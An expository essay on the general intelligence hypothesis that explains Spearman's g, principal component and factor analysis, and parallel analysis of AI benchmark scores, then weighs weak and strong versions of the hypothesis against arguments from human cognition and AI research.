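# The general intelligence hypothesis in its weak and strong versions

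## Background: general factors in human test scores and in AI benchmarks

The general intelligence hypothesis is that one underlying capacity explains how well a system does across many different tasks. Psychologists have argued since 1904 about whether this is true of people. The hypothesis also matters for artificial intelligence because new AI models tend to improve on many kinds of task together, including mathematics, programming, science and reading. One thing inside the model may have improved, or many separate things may have. The weak version is only that scores on different tasks rise and fall together, so that one number summarises most of them. The strong version is that a single capacity causes the performance, so that raising it improves performance on every task. Researchers study both versions with statistical tools that psychologists first developed to study schoolchildren.

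### Spearman's finding

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. At a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow, he collected the pupils' class ranks in classics, French, English and mathematics, adjusted for age. He added a ranking of their musical ability and a test of how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. Then he calculated the correlation between each pair of measures.

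The number he used was the correlation, written r. For each pupil, take the distance from the average on one test (x) and on another (y), multiply the two, and add up the products over all pupils. The total is large and positive when the boys who are above average on one test are mostly above average on the other. Dividing it by √(Σx² · Σy²) puts it on a fixed scale, where 1 means that the two sets of scores move in perfect step, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises. Spearman applied the formula to ranks instead of raw measurements. He found these values:

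| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| *Loading on g* | *0.96* | *0.88* | *0.80* | *0.75* | *0.67* | *0.65* |

Every correlation is positive, a pattern that psychologists call the positive manifold and have found repeatedly in other sets of mental tests. Musical ability correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with pitch discrimination (0.40), which is hard to explain if each measure draws on its own family of skills.

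Spearman's explanation was that every measure reflects both a common function shared by all of them and a specific factor unique to that measure. The common function later became known as the general factor, or g. Today, g refers to the single statistical dimension that accounts for the largest share of what a set of tests has in common. A test's loading on a factor is how strongly the test is related to it, usually measured as the correlation between the two. The bottom row of the table gives the loadings from a modern analysis of Spearman's data.

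His explanation predicts that if g is the only thing two tests share, their correlation will equal the product of their loadings. For French and music, that product is 0.88 × 0.65, or 0.57, which matches the observed correlation. For pitch and music, it is 0.44, and the observed correlation is 0.40. On this account, music and pitch correlate only weakly because both have low loadings, and classics correlates well with all the other tests because its loading is close to 1.

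The evidence was thin by later standards. Spearman's main results on pitch were based on the 22 boys who took music lessons. He also corrected his correlations upwards for measurement error, and one corrected value from a village school was 1.01, above the possible maximum. He cautiously attributed the correlations to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and left the nature of that function out of the paper.

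Psychologists after Spearman found that g plus specific factors was too simple a model. Some tests correlate more closely than their loadings on g predict, so most current models keep g and add group factors, such as verbal or spatial ability, that affect some tests and not others. In modern sets of tests, g usually accounts for about 40 to 50 percent of the variance in people's scores, though *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40 to 60 percent. It also does not depend much on the choice of tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that when a large group of people takes two different and varied sets of tests, the two resulting g factors correlate highly, but that the cause of the correlations between tests remains unknown. Rival explanations, some of which involve no general capacity, appeared within a few years of Spearman's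 paper.

### How much one dimension accounts for

Most studies of AI models measure the general factor by principal component analysis. The method starts from a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test. The analyst rescales every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with more widely spread scores don't count for more. The total variance of K tests is then K. Next, the analyst finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across test-takers. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would inflate the variance. This sum is the first principal component. Its variance is called its eigenvalue, and the eigenvalue divided by K is its share of the total variance. The second component is the sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, under the same limit on the weights. Each later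 component is found the same way and is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, until K components account for all the variance.

Suppose there are three tests and each pair correlates at 0.6. No test differs from the others, so the best weights are equal, at 1/√3 each. The variance of a plain sum of the three scores is the three variances plus each pair's correlation counted twice: 3 + 6 × 0.6 = 6.6. The weights divide this by 3, which leaves 2.2. The first component therefore accounts for 2.2 of the 3 units, or 73 percent, and the other two components have 0.4 each. For any number of tests that all correlate at the same positive r, the same steps give

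first eigenvalue = 1 + (K − 1)r.

Factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work, models each score as a loading times an unobserved common factor, plus a remainder that is specific to that test and includes its measurement error. The analyst estimates the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between tests. In the three-test example, two equal loadings must multiply to 0.6, so each loading is √0.6, or about 0.77. The factor accounts for the square of the loading, or 60 percent, of the variance in each test's scores.

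The same three tests give 73 percent by principal component analysis and 60 percent by factor analysis. Principal component analysis models all the variance, so its first component includes some of the variance specific to each test, including random error. Factor analysis separates that variance from the common factor. When every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the gap between the two methods is (1 − r)/K for K tests. It shrinks as the number of tests grows but is large for the sets of four or five common in AI research.

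*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to four short tests of reasoning, speed and mental flexibility from a large British health study. The first principal component accounted for 55 percent of the variance and the common factor for 40 percent. A gap of that size between a figure for people and a figure for AI models can come from the method alone, so anyone comparing them needs to check which method produced each one.

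Principal component analysis can summarize any table of numbers without assuming anything about what produced them. Factor analysis assumes that a common factor underlies the scores, but a good fit does not prove that anything in the test-takers corresponds to that factor.

### What chance alone produces

If three tests are uncorrelated, the first component still accounts for 33 percent of the variance, because the formula with r = 0 gives an eigenvalue of 1 out of a total of 3. A first component of that size in three tests is therefore no evidence of even a modest general factor. For five uncorrelated tests, the figure would be 20 percent.

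Real data sit above even that floor, because unrelated columns in a small sample correlate somewhat by chance, and the method looks for the combination of columns that makes the most of those correlations. In 1965 the psychologist John Horn proposed parallel analysis, which corrects for this by comparing the real eigenvalues with eigenvalues from random data of the same size. A common way to get the random data is to shuffle each column separately. Each test keeps its own set of scores, but the scores no longer belong to the same test-takers, so any remaining correlation is due to chance. After thousands of shuffles, the analyst keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is above the 95th percentile, the level that only one shuffled table in twenty exceeds.

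In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) did this for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, shuffling each set of scores 10,000 times. The last column shows how large a first component the shuffled scores could produce.

| Tests | Models | Share for unrelated tests, with unlimited data | Share at the 95th percentile of shuffled data |
|---|---|---|---|
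| 4 | 22 | 25% | 45% |
| 5 | 19 | 20% | 41% |
| 6 | 9 | 17% | 49% |
| 5 | 7 | 20% | 58% |

With nine models and six tests, the first component of shuffled scores reached an eigenvalue of 2.91 out of 6, or 48.5 percent of the variance. A first component explaining 45 percent, which would be respectable in human data, would therefore have been indistinguishable from noise. The real scores gave a first eigenvalue of 3.73, which exceeded the shuffled value. Their second eigenvalue was 1.49. An older rule of thumb, which keeps any component with an eigenvalue above 1, would have counted this as a second factor, but Krakauer did not keep it because shuffled data reached 1.92.

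Parallel analysis guards only against chance correlation. If all the scores rise together for some uninteresting reason, shuffling destroys that pattern too, so the real data will easily pass the test.

### When the test-takers are AI models

AI researchers use benchmarks much as psychologists use mental tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. MMLU covers general knowledge across many subjects, GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic problems, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. Researchers can put models in the rows of a table and benchmarks in the columns and run the same calculations as for human test scores, but several assumptions that psychologists can usually make do not carry over to models.

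Models are few. Cox and colleagues had complete scores on all four tests for 15,029 people. Krakauer assembled 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, and only 19 of them had scores on all five of his core benchmarks. The gaps are not random either. Old models lack scores on benchmarks that did not exist when they came out, and developers of new models often stop reporting the old ones. Benchmarks also wear out: once every leading model scores above 90 percent there is little variance left to analyse, and researchers move on to something harder. <br>

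Models are also related to one another, whereas psychologists can sample people more or less independently from a population. Of Krakauer's 39 models, 21 came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and developers often build a new model on the design or data of the previous one. Even rival companies train on overlapping collections of internet text. Counting models therefore overstates the number of separate observations, and two benchmarks may correlate because the same text helps with both.

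Release order is probably the most important confounder in correlations between AI benchmarks. Recent models generally outperform early ones on all kinds of tasks, so pooling models from several years makes any two benchmarks correlate. Vocabulary and long-jump distance would correlate strongly in a class of five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds for the same reason. Spearman addressed this problem by comparing each boy's rank in school with his rank by age. Cox and colleagues, whose volunteers were aged 44 to 81, found that correcting for age and sex reduced the general factor's share of the variance from 40 to 32 percent. The equivalent for AI models is date adjustment, in which the analyst removes the part of each score that release date predicts before looking for factors. On Krakauer's five core benchmarks, release date accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance in scores.

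Finally, developers know the main benchmarks in advance and optimise their models for them, and the people who write new benchmarks know what current models can do. The effect on the correlations depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. Post-training is all the further training that turns the pretrained model into a usable product, for instance on examples of well-answered requests. A large part of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the attempts that earned a high reward, such as code that passed its tests, more likely in future.

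More pretraining tends to raise scores on many benchmarks at once, as one would expect if it improved a general capacity. But post-training can target a single skill, and a company with enough money can target mathematics, programming and science separately and release the results as one model. Outsiders would see the scores rise together in that case too. Researchers can tell these cases apart directly by copying a model, training one copy further on a single task, and comparing the two copies on everything else, which they can't do with people.

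## The weak and the strong version stated exactly

The weak version of the general intelligence hypothesis can be true even if developers train each skill separately, but the strong version is true only if there is a single capacity. Each version also combines two claims that can come apart:

1. Correlation: across systems, scores on different tasks correlate positively.
2. Prediction: one number per system predicts most of its scores, including scores that played no part in computing the number.
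3. Single cause: the correlation comes from one capacity inside each system.
4. Transfer: raising that capacity by any route improves performance on all tasks, including those on which the system never trained.

The weak version consists of the correlation and prediction claims, and the strong version consists of the single-cause and transfer claims. Researchers have no agreed labels for these claims, so "weak" and "strong" are used here as names for the two pairs. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) comes closest to this usage, but it applies the labels to a hypothesis about computing power.

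### What would refute each claim

Krakauer's formal test of the correlation claim requires every pair of benchmarks to correlate above zero, with at least five models behind each pair. One reliably negative correlation would refute the claim. Reliability matters because the samples are small. In Krakauer's data, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, correlate at 0.04, which passes the test. But with nine models, for example, a result of 0.04 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

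Even a perfect positive manifold does not guarantee that one number predicts much. Suppose that every pair of tasks correlates at r, and that a researcher adds up each system's scores on m tasks to predict its score on one more. The share of variance that the sum accounts for is

mr² / (1 + (m − 1)r).

If every pair of tasks correlates at r = 0.1, scores on nine tasks account for 5 percent of the variance in a tenth. If every pair correlates at r = 0.6, they account for 56 percent. All the correlations are positive in both cases, but if "predicts" means accounting for more than half of the variance, the prediction claim is true only in the second case.

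The prediction has to be for a task left out of the calculation, because a number computed from a set of scores will always fit those scores to some extent. The left-out task should also be unlike the others, since one programming test can predict another without any general factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and whose questions were not in the training data, then checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. But outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing what was in its training data. Benchmarks on which the top models do badly may also attract more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

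A score can predict performance without showing what causes it. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* compares IQ to an imaginary "football quotient". Two players with the same quotient could have different skills. The quotient would still account for much of the difference between players, and would probably work passably for basketball players too, but nobody would conclude from this that footballers have a single football capacity.

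If the single-cause claim is true, then among systems with the same amount of the capacity, performance on unrelated tasks should show little correlation. Researchers would refute the claim if they found that several separate causes produced the correlations, for instance if the correlations disappeared once they controlled for how much mathematics, code and science training each model had received.

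Krakauer distinguishes a "mechanistic" general factor, which comes from a shared mechanism such as the transformer (the neural-network design behind most language models), from a "statistical" one, which comes from shared training text or from later models being better at everything. To test which it was, he removed the general factor from the scores in each of two periods and checked whether the same benchmarks still clustered together. The broad split between reasoning and execution benchmarks persisted but some finer groupings did not, so he called the result mixed. This is better evidence about the groups than about the general factor, which could have one cause or many whether or not the groups are stable. The transformer is also an unlikely cause because correlations come from differences between models. A design that all the models share equally cannot produce them, although differences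 in how much training each model received could.

The transfer claim is the easiest to test experimentally. It would be false if further training raised a model's general score without improving its performance on tasks left out of that training. A defender might reply that the training had improved some specific skills but not the general capacity. That reply makes the claim impossible to refute, unless the defender can say in advance how to detect a rise in general capacity without looking at the tasks left out of training. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object to the strong form of the scaling hypothesis on similar grounds, because it doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when.

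In *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, one proponent argues that nobody could clearly distinguish a general AI at or below human level from a very capable non-general system by its outward behaviour. The same proponent names some observations that would count against general intelligence: much greater diversity in the cognitive abilities of animals, and people generalising less well than they do. These are hard to use as tests because nobody knows how diverse animal minds should be if general intelligence did not exist.

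"Untrained" also needs a definition. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, distinguishes degrees of novelty, from new cases of a familiar task, to unforeseen situations across related tasks, to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. The strong version covers the whole range, so a model that solves new algebra problems after algebra training provides almost no evidence for it. *Defining Intelligence*, by the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai, similarly ties intelligence to completing novel goals, and warns that current AI training and testing are likely to produce achievement or expertise instead.

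A fair statement of the transfer claim must also limit "all tasks" to tasks on which better thinking could help. *General intelligence*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives a counterexample to the literal reading from cryptography. Someone picks a long random string and publishes only its hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and, if the method is secure, infeasible to reverse. A trivial program with the string stored inside it can output the string, but no amount of general intelligence would be enough to work it out.

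### How the claims map onto published distinctions

Krakauer separates psychometric g, the first principal component of a set of cognitive tests, from psychological g, a single capacity that explains why the tests correlate. Psychologists have proposed several candidates for psychological g, including Spearman's "mental energy", processing speed and a particular network of brain regions. Serpico and Frixione (2018) make much the same distinction in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, calling the mechanism "neurocognitive g". They describe psychometric g as a property of a population. A correlation between tests exists only across many people's scores. Likewise, the weak version can't be true or false of a single AI model, whereas the strong version can.

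Psychometric g roughly matches the weak version, and psychological g matches the single-cause claim. Neither term covers transfer. For example, processing speed could be the only reason people's scores correlate, even if no training could increase it.

The article *General intelligence* concerns something different from both, namely whatever lets humans, unlike chimpanzees, learn a huge variety of skills that evolution never gave them as instincts. It argues that someone trying to build the first flying machine should ask how birds stay up at all, not whether some pigeons are better all-round fliers than others. A capacity that every human had equally would produce no correlation between their test scores, so the absence of a positive manifold would refute the single-cause claim without showing that people lack a general capacity. The article also attributes the human advantage to a set of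 factors, such as new algorithms and bigger brains, that help with subproblems common to many tasks. There may then be several causes, each of which improves nearly everything, which would make the single-cause claim false but have practical consequences close to those of the transfer claim.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, and doing so makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. They do all of it because customers want models with many capabilities. Benchmark scores look about the same in either world, although Epoch AI considers a small second component in the scores,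 nicknamed "Claudiness", slight evidence for the contingent one.

In the contingent world, the weak version is true and the strong version is false. The deep world goes further than the strong version, because developers there can't improve one skill alone. Under the transfer claim, a model can still get better at chess by memorising openings. The claim is only that a rise in the general capacity helps everywhere. Many intermediate cases are possible between the two worlds, and Epoch AI expects at least some generalisation across tasks.

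*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, deals with the design of the system itself. It calls general intelligence compact if there are efficient algorithms that work across real-world problems and are not assemblies of narrower ones. General intelligence is an ensemble if any efficient general system has to combine many narrow problem-solvers, choosing among them or creating new ones as needed. Getting better at prediction in one domain reliably helps in others under the compact hypothesis, but need not under the ensemble hypothesis. The essay therefore links the distinction to how fast AI could advance.

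One commenter objected that there are three possibilities: a single process that handles every task unchanged, a system that builds special-purpose processes for new tasks, and a fixed collection of specialists. The essay's author replied that "ensemble" mostly meant a system that builds its own specialists. Such a system doesn't fit neatly into either version. The part that builds specialists could be a single cause of good performance everywhere, and improving it would help with all future learning. But the author expected this to mainly speed up learning in new domains, with little immediate improvement in existing skills. Improving one specialist would also leave the others unchanged.

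Compactness does not guarantee transfer either. The commenter noted that even a system with one general process would learn facts about particular arrangements of chess pieces, and those facts would not help it play Go.

| | Correlation and prediction | Single cause | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychometric g | Yes for correlation; prediction of new tests needs checking | Left open | Left open |
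| Psychological g | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| Deep world | Yes | Yes | Yes, from every improvement |
| Contingent world | Yes, because developers improve everything | No | No |
| Compact intelligence | Yes, if systems differ in the quality of the general algorithm | Yes | Yes, except for task-specific knowledge |
| Ensemble intelligence | Possible | Possible, if one mechanism builds the parts | Only from improvements to that mechanism |

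### What the hypothesis is not

The hypothesis is distinct from the claim that human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible, though people often treat the two as equivalent. A developer could build a human-level system one skill at a time, with no capacity common to those skills. Such a system could meet the definition of general intelligence that *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from, which is adequate ability across many domains with no severe gap in any of them. Serpico and Frixione report that most AI architectures of their time were not based on the assumption that human-level intelligence requires a single mechanism. The strong version could also be true of systems that never reach human level. The article *General intelligence* raises the possibility of a mind weaker than a human's but still highly general.

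*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* sets out a more extreme view, that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. None of the four claims requires this, since a capacity can be general and still come in degrees.

In Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's weak form of the scaling hypothesis, a model's error on unseen test data falls as computing power increases, following a power law, error = a × computeᵏ, where k is negative. They cite values of k from −0.07 to −0.35, so ten times the computing power would cut the error by 15 to 55 percent. In their strong form, new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. Neither form requires a single general capacity, because a larger model trained on more data could pick up thousands of separate skills. Scaling could also stall even if the strong version of the general intelligence hypothesis were true, because raising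 the general capacity might take a new algorithm.

Universal intelligence is a definition, and the hypothesis is a claim about how the world works. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They made it precise as a weighted sum over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1:

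Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit description less than a billionth, so an agent that fails in simple environments can't make up for it in complex ones. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

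The formula leaves out how the agent earns its rewards. The philosopher Ned Block had objected to purely behavioural tests of intelligence with the example of a machine that converses convincingly by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter answered that a machine that succeeds across a huge range of environments is intelligent by their definition, however it works inside. Such a table could have a very high Υ, but correcting one entry would improve nothing else, so the strong version would be false of it. The weak version does not follow from the definition either, since one can average scores whether or not they are correlated.

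Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also define general intelligence by the breadth of goals and environments in which a system succeeds. They deny that it is a unified capacity or that it reduces to one number without arbitrary choices. Any index needs weights, and weights that seem equally reasonable can give very different results. Legg and Hutter concede that their measure has this problem to some extent, because agents' relative scores can depend on the kind of computer used to define K.

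How much the weights matter depends partly on whether the weak version is true. Suppose two researchers each build an index from five tasks, with no task in common. If every pair of tasks correlates at 0.6, the two indexes correlate at 0.88 and will rank systems in much the same order. If every pair correlates at 0.1, the indexes correlate at only 0.36, and the ranking depends heavily on whose tasks were used. Strong correlations therefore partly answer Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection, but only for the kinds of task that someone has tested, while the objection covers every goal a system might have.

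### Four test cases

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no general capacity to improve. Faster search made it better only at chess. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still have been a formidable player if someone had changed the rules, while Deep Blue would have been useless until people reprogrammed it. They rank it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked, because the learner can exploit easy patterns in many environments. Deep Blue alone can't refute the weak version, because testing that version requires comparing several systems. A set containing a chess program, a route planner and a speech recogniser would refute it, since each would be best at its own task and hopeless at the others. Any statement of the hypothesis must therefore include which systems it covers, and evidence about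 language models won't settle it for all possible machines.

AlphaGo, the program with which Google's AI company DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned much of its skill from experience, but it was confined to Go. *General intelligence* gives the example of a prank phone call the night before the match, which might have helped AlphaGo win by tiring its opponent, but AlphaGo had no way to learn about phones or sleep. Its learning method was less narrow than the finished program. DeepMind's later AlphaZero used one algorithm to learn Go, chess and shogi, with a separately trained network for each game. A better algorithm could have improved all three networks, while further training of the Go network would have left the chess network unchanged. The transfer claim can therefore be true of a learning method and false of the systems it produces. Even if the algorithm counts as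 AlphaZero's general capacity, "by any route" is too strong for AlphaZero.

Language models are hard to classify. Epoch AI says AI looked like the deep world when early language models, trained only to predict the next piece of web text, were beating specialised systems at many language tasks. But web text is full of translations, summaries and answered questions, so it is unclear how many of those tasks the models had not already practised in training. Developers now also invest heavily in specialised data and in practice environments for particular industries. That looks more like the contingent world, although this training might still transfer widely.

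Finally, a firm could answer any question by passing it to the right specialist, such as a chemist, a lawyer or an engineer. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* mentions networks of specialists as one way to build a good generalist. Among many such firms, the richer ones can afford better people in every department, so scores in chemistry and law will correlate, and a single number will predict a firm's score in engineering fairly well. The weak version is therefore true of these firms, but the strong version is false because a better chemist improves only the answers about chemistry. A bigger budget would improve every department if the managers spread it around, but they would be paying for each skill separately, as in the contingent world.

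An AI system could be built like this firm. Legg and Hutter describe a computer with separate algorithms for shape patterns, number sequences, verbal analogies and poems. It might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless for anything else. IQ tests rest on the assumption that the test-taker is not a collection of algorithms designed for the test, which is safe to assume about people but not about AI systems.

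## Arguments from human intelligence and from learning theory

Test scores alone cannot show whether a positive manifold has one cause or many, so defenders of the strong version look for other evidence. Most start by pointing out that people have learned to do calculus, write software and fly to the Moon, although none of these skills helped their ancestors survive.

### The comparison with chimpanzees

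The argument from human range has four steps:

1. People master a huge number of skills that evolution never selected for.
2. Chimpanzees do not, although they are close relatives with brains about a third the size of human ones.
3. Evolution cannot have given people a separate instinct for each of these skills, because nobody needed most of them until recently.
4. The skills must therefore have subproblems in common, and something in human brains must be unusually good at those subproblems.

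Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Captaining a ship and forging a sword both require planning in stages and correcting one's movements while making them, so a brain that improved at those two things would improve at both trades, even though an ancient Greek would have thought them unrelated. Proponents conclude that people tend to underestimate how much different tasks have in common, because they can't see the brain processes the tasks share. People can also overestimate how much tasks have in common. Some experts wrongly expected that superhuman play at Go would require general AI.

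One objection to the fourth step is that the difference may lie in culture rather than the brain. In a 2017 essay, Chollet pointed out that children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, answers that brains evolve to rely on whatever the environment always supplies. The visual cortex also develops badly without visual input, but it doesn't follow that the environment stores the ability to see. This shows that an inborn capacity can depend on culture to develop, but not how much each contributes. People had brains of modern size for thousands of years before they built civilisations, which suggests that accumulated knowledge contributed a lot.

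The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is good evidence that some changes to a brain help with almost everything. It doesn't do much to show a single cause, because the two species differ in many ways at once, including brain size, language and length of childhood. As with AlphaZero, it supports the transfer claim mainly for the ability to learn, not for the skills themselves.

### Whether generality is all or nothing

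*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* uses two analogies to support the more extreme view, that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. The first is to Turing-completeness. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A system that falls just short of this cannot do some of those computations at any speed. The second is to probability theory, where a few simple requirements for consistent reasoning leave only one possible set of rules.

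The essay then argues that human thought is universal in a similar way. People can form a concept of any mathematical object. They can also bundle many parts into a new concept that follows its own rules, as when a sequence of chess moves becomes a strategy or a mass of traders becomes a market. Any agent has to do this, because the world is too big to represent in full detail. An agent can't know in advance which concepts it will need, so it must be able to model anything.

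The problem with the first analogy is that Turing-completeness is easy to achieve, as the author notes. An ordinary laptop has it, apart from its limited memory, but is not generally intelligent. Two universal systems can differ enormously in how much time and data they need to learn something. The author allows for such differences, since the general component of a mind may have more or less computing power, the mind may seldom use it, and instincts may override it. But these all vary by degree, and they would explain much of the difference in performance between two minds that both had the property.

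In the comments, one critic agreed that a system is either universal or not, but expected no jump in ability when it became universal. The critic thought that the complexity and generality of what a model has learned increase gradually and at some point cross the threshold. The proponent replied that a universal system could keep building new concepts on its own earlier ones, without outside feedback, and that this would change how it thinks. The critic answered that AI development already has feedback loops, such as AI helping researchers to build better AI, and saw no reason why the new one should be much more powerful. Turing-completeness can't settle this disagreement, because it concerns what a system can compute in principle, and the two were arguing about how fast abilities grow in practice.

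The claim is also hard to test. If someone tells a language model that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1, it can work out 3 + vulpnftj. According to the essay, the model is probably only filling a blank in a stored arithmetic routine. Language models probably do everything this way, using more abstract routines for harder tasks. The critic suggested removing a scientific field from a model's training data and checking whether the model could reinvent it. The proponent had already raised a problem with such tests. A model that has read all of science might make a real discovery just by combining two distant ideas, and this might not count as general intelligence. Discoveries that required decades of new concepts would be more convincing, but most people couldn't make those either.

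### Whether people are general at all

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject the starting point of the argument from human range. They say people are specialists in what mattered for survival, such as walking, seeing and planning. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but writing a program that plays far better is not difficult. In their view, he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, a co-author, made the same case on a podcast in December 2025. He said people are bad at chess because it requires searching a huge tree of possible moves, and human memory is too small for that.

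Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine and could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He found it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real brains never have unlimited time or memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

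They add that people feel general because they can't see their own blind spots. A defender of the all-or-nothing view had instead argued that if people lacked general intelligence, some animals would succeed by doing things no human could ever understand, and that nobody has found such an animal. LeCun, quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), answers this kind of argument by saying that people can only consider the problems they can think of. A pattern beyond human understanding might look like noise, so the lack of known blind spots is weak evidence that there are none.

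Much of this dispute is about the word "general". In the chimpanzee argument, it means that people can learn far more kinds of things than other animals can. Goldfeder and colleagues use it to mean good performance across all possible tasks. Both sides can be right, because people could learn a million trades that chimpanzees can't and still be hopeless at nearly every conceivable task. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* made a similar distinction, that people can learn anything but not everything. The strong version depends only on the comparison with other systems, on tasks where better thinking could help.

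Goldfeder and colleagues make another argument that does bear on the strong version. They say that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each one, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it. This assumes that effort spent on one task does little to help with others, which is the point at issue. If tasks share subproblems, as the chimpanzee argument implies, a system can solve each shared subproblem once and reuse the solution.

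Their other evidence is more direct. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks must share its limited capacity or require conflicting changes to its parameters. DeepMind made dramatic progress in predicting protein structures by building AlphaFold for that problem alone. Some large models also send each input to a specialised subset of their parameters. But these authors accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, so the question is how often tasks share structure.

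Goldfeder and colleagues want developers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to beat people at anything they do and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. If one learning mechanism could do all this, the transfer claim would be largely true of that mechanism, whatever people called it. They expect, however, that it will take a variety of models working together.

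### From human g to machines

Another argument starts from differences between people. The blogger Scott Alexander makes it in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) to answer the complaint that people who worry about superintelligence treat intelligence as a mystical essence.

His first premise is that concepts are bundles of useful correlations. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than someone's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping things and so on. This requires that the different kinds of strength go together, but not that strength has an essence. If they didn't go together, the word would be useless. The concept stops working in close cases, such as Tyson against Arnold Schwarzenegger, where one might box better and the other lift more.

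The next premise is that intellectual abilities are also correlated. Alexander reports that scores on the verbal and mathematical halves of the SAT, the American college admissions test, correlate at 0.72, close to the 0.76 correlation between left-hand and right-hand grip strength. A correlation of 0.72 means that one score accounts for 52 percent of the variance in the other, so some people can still be excellent writers and poor at algebra.

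Alexander then extends the pattern beyond people. Humans do better than chimpanzees, cows and fish on both halves of the SAT, and GPT-4 does better than GPT-2 on both. He attributes this mostly to size, meaning the number of neurons in animals and the amount of computing power and training data in AI. He relies on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that adding computing power and data has repeatedly worked better than building human knowledge into AI systems. Alexander concludes that a big enough, cleverly arranged network with enough data will surpass people in many ways at once.

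The comparison of IQ with a "football quotient" comes from a reply to this post that disputes the inference from human intelligence to machine intelligence. Both halves of the SAT are written tests, so a correlation between them is not surprising. On a football test with a written and a physical part, GPT-4 would do very well on the first and couldn't even attempt the second, while a trained monkey might do the opposite. GPT-4 could answer bar exam questions but couldn't represent a client because it had no long-term memory. Voyager, a system that used a language model to play the video game Minecraft, could mine diamonds but couldn't build a house because its vision was poor. According to the reply, it makes no sense to ask whether GPT-3 or a self-driving car is smarter.

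The reply's explanation is that nearly all people share one brain design. Almost everyone has working vision, memory, language and control of movement, so tests of people measure differences in how well the same parts work, and the general factor describes those differences. An AI system may lack one of these parts, and human data cannot show which abilities would still correlate without it.

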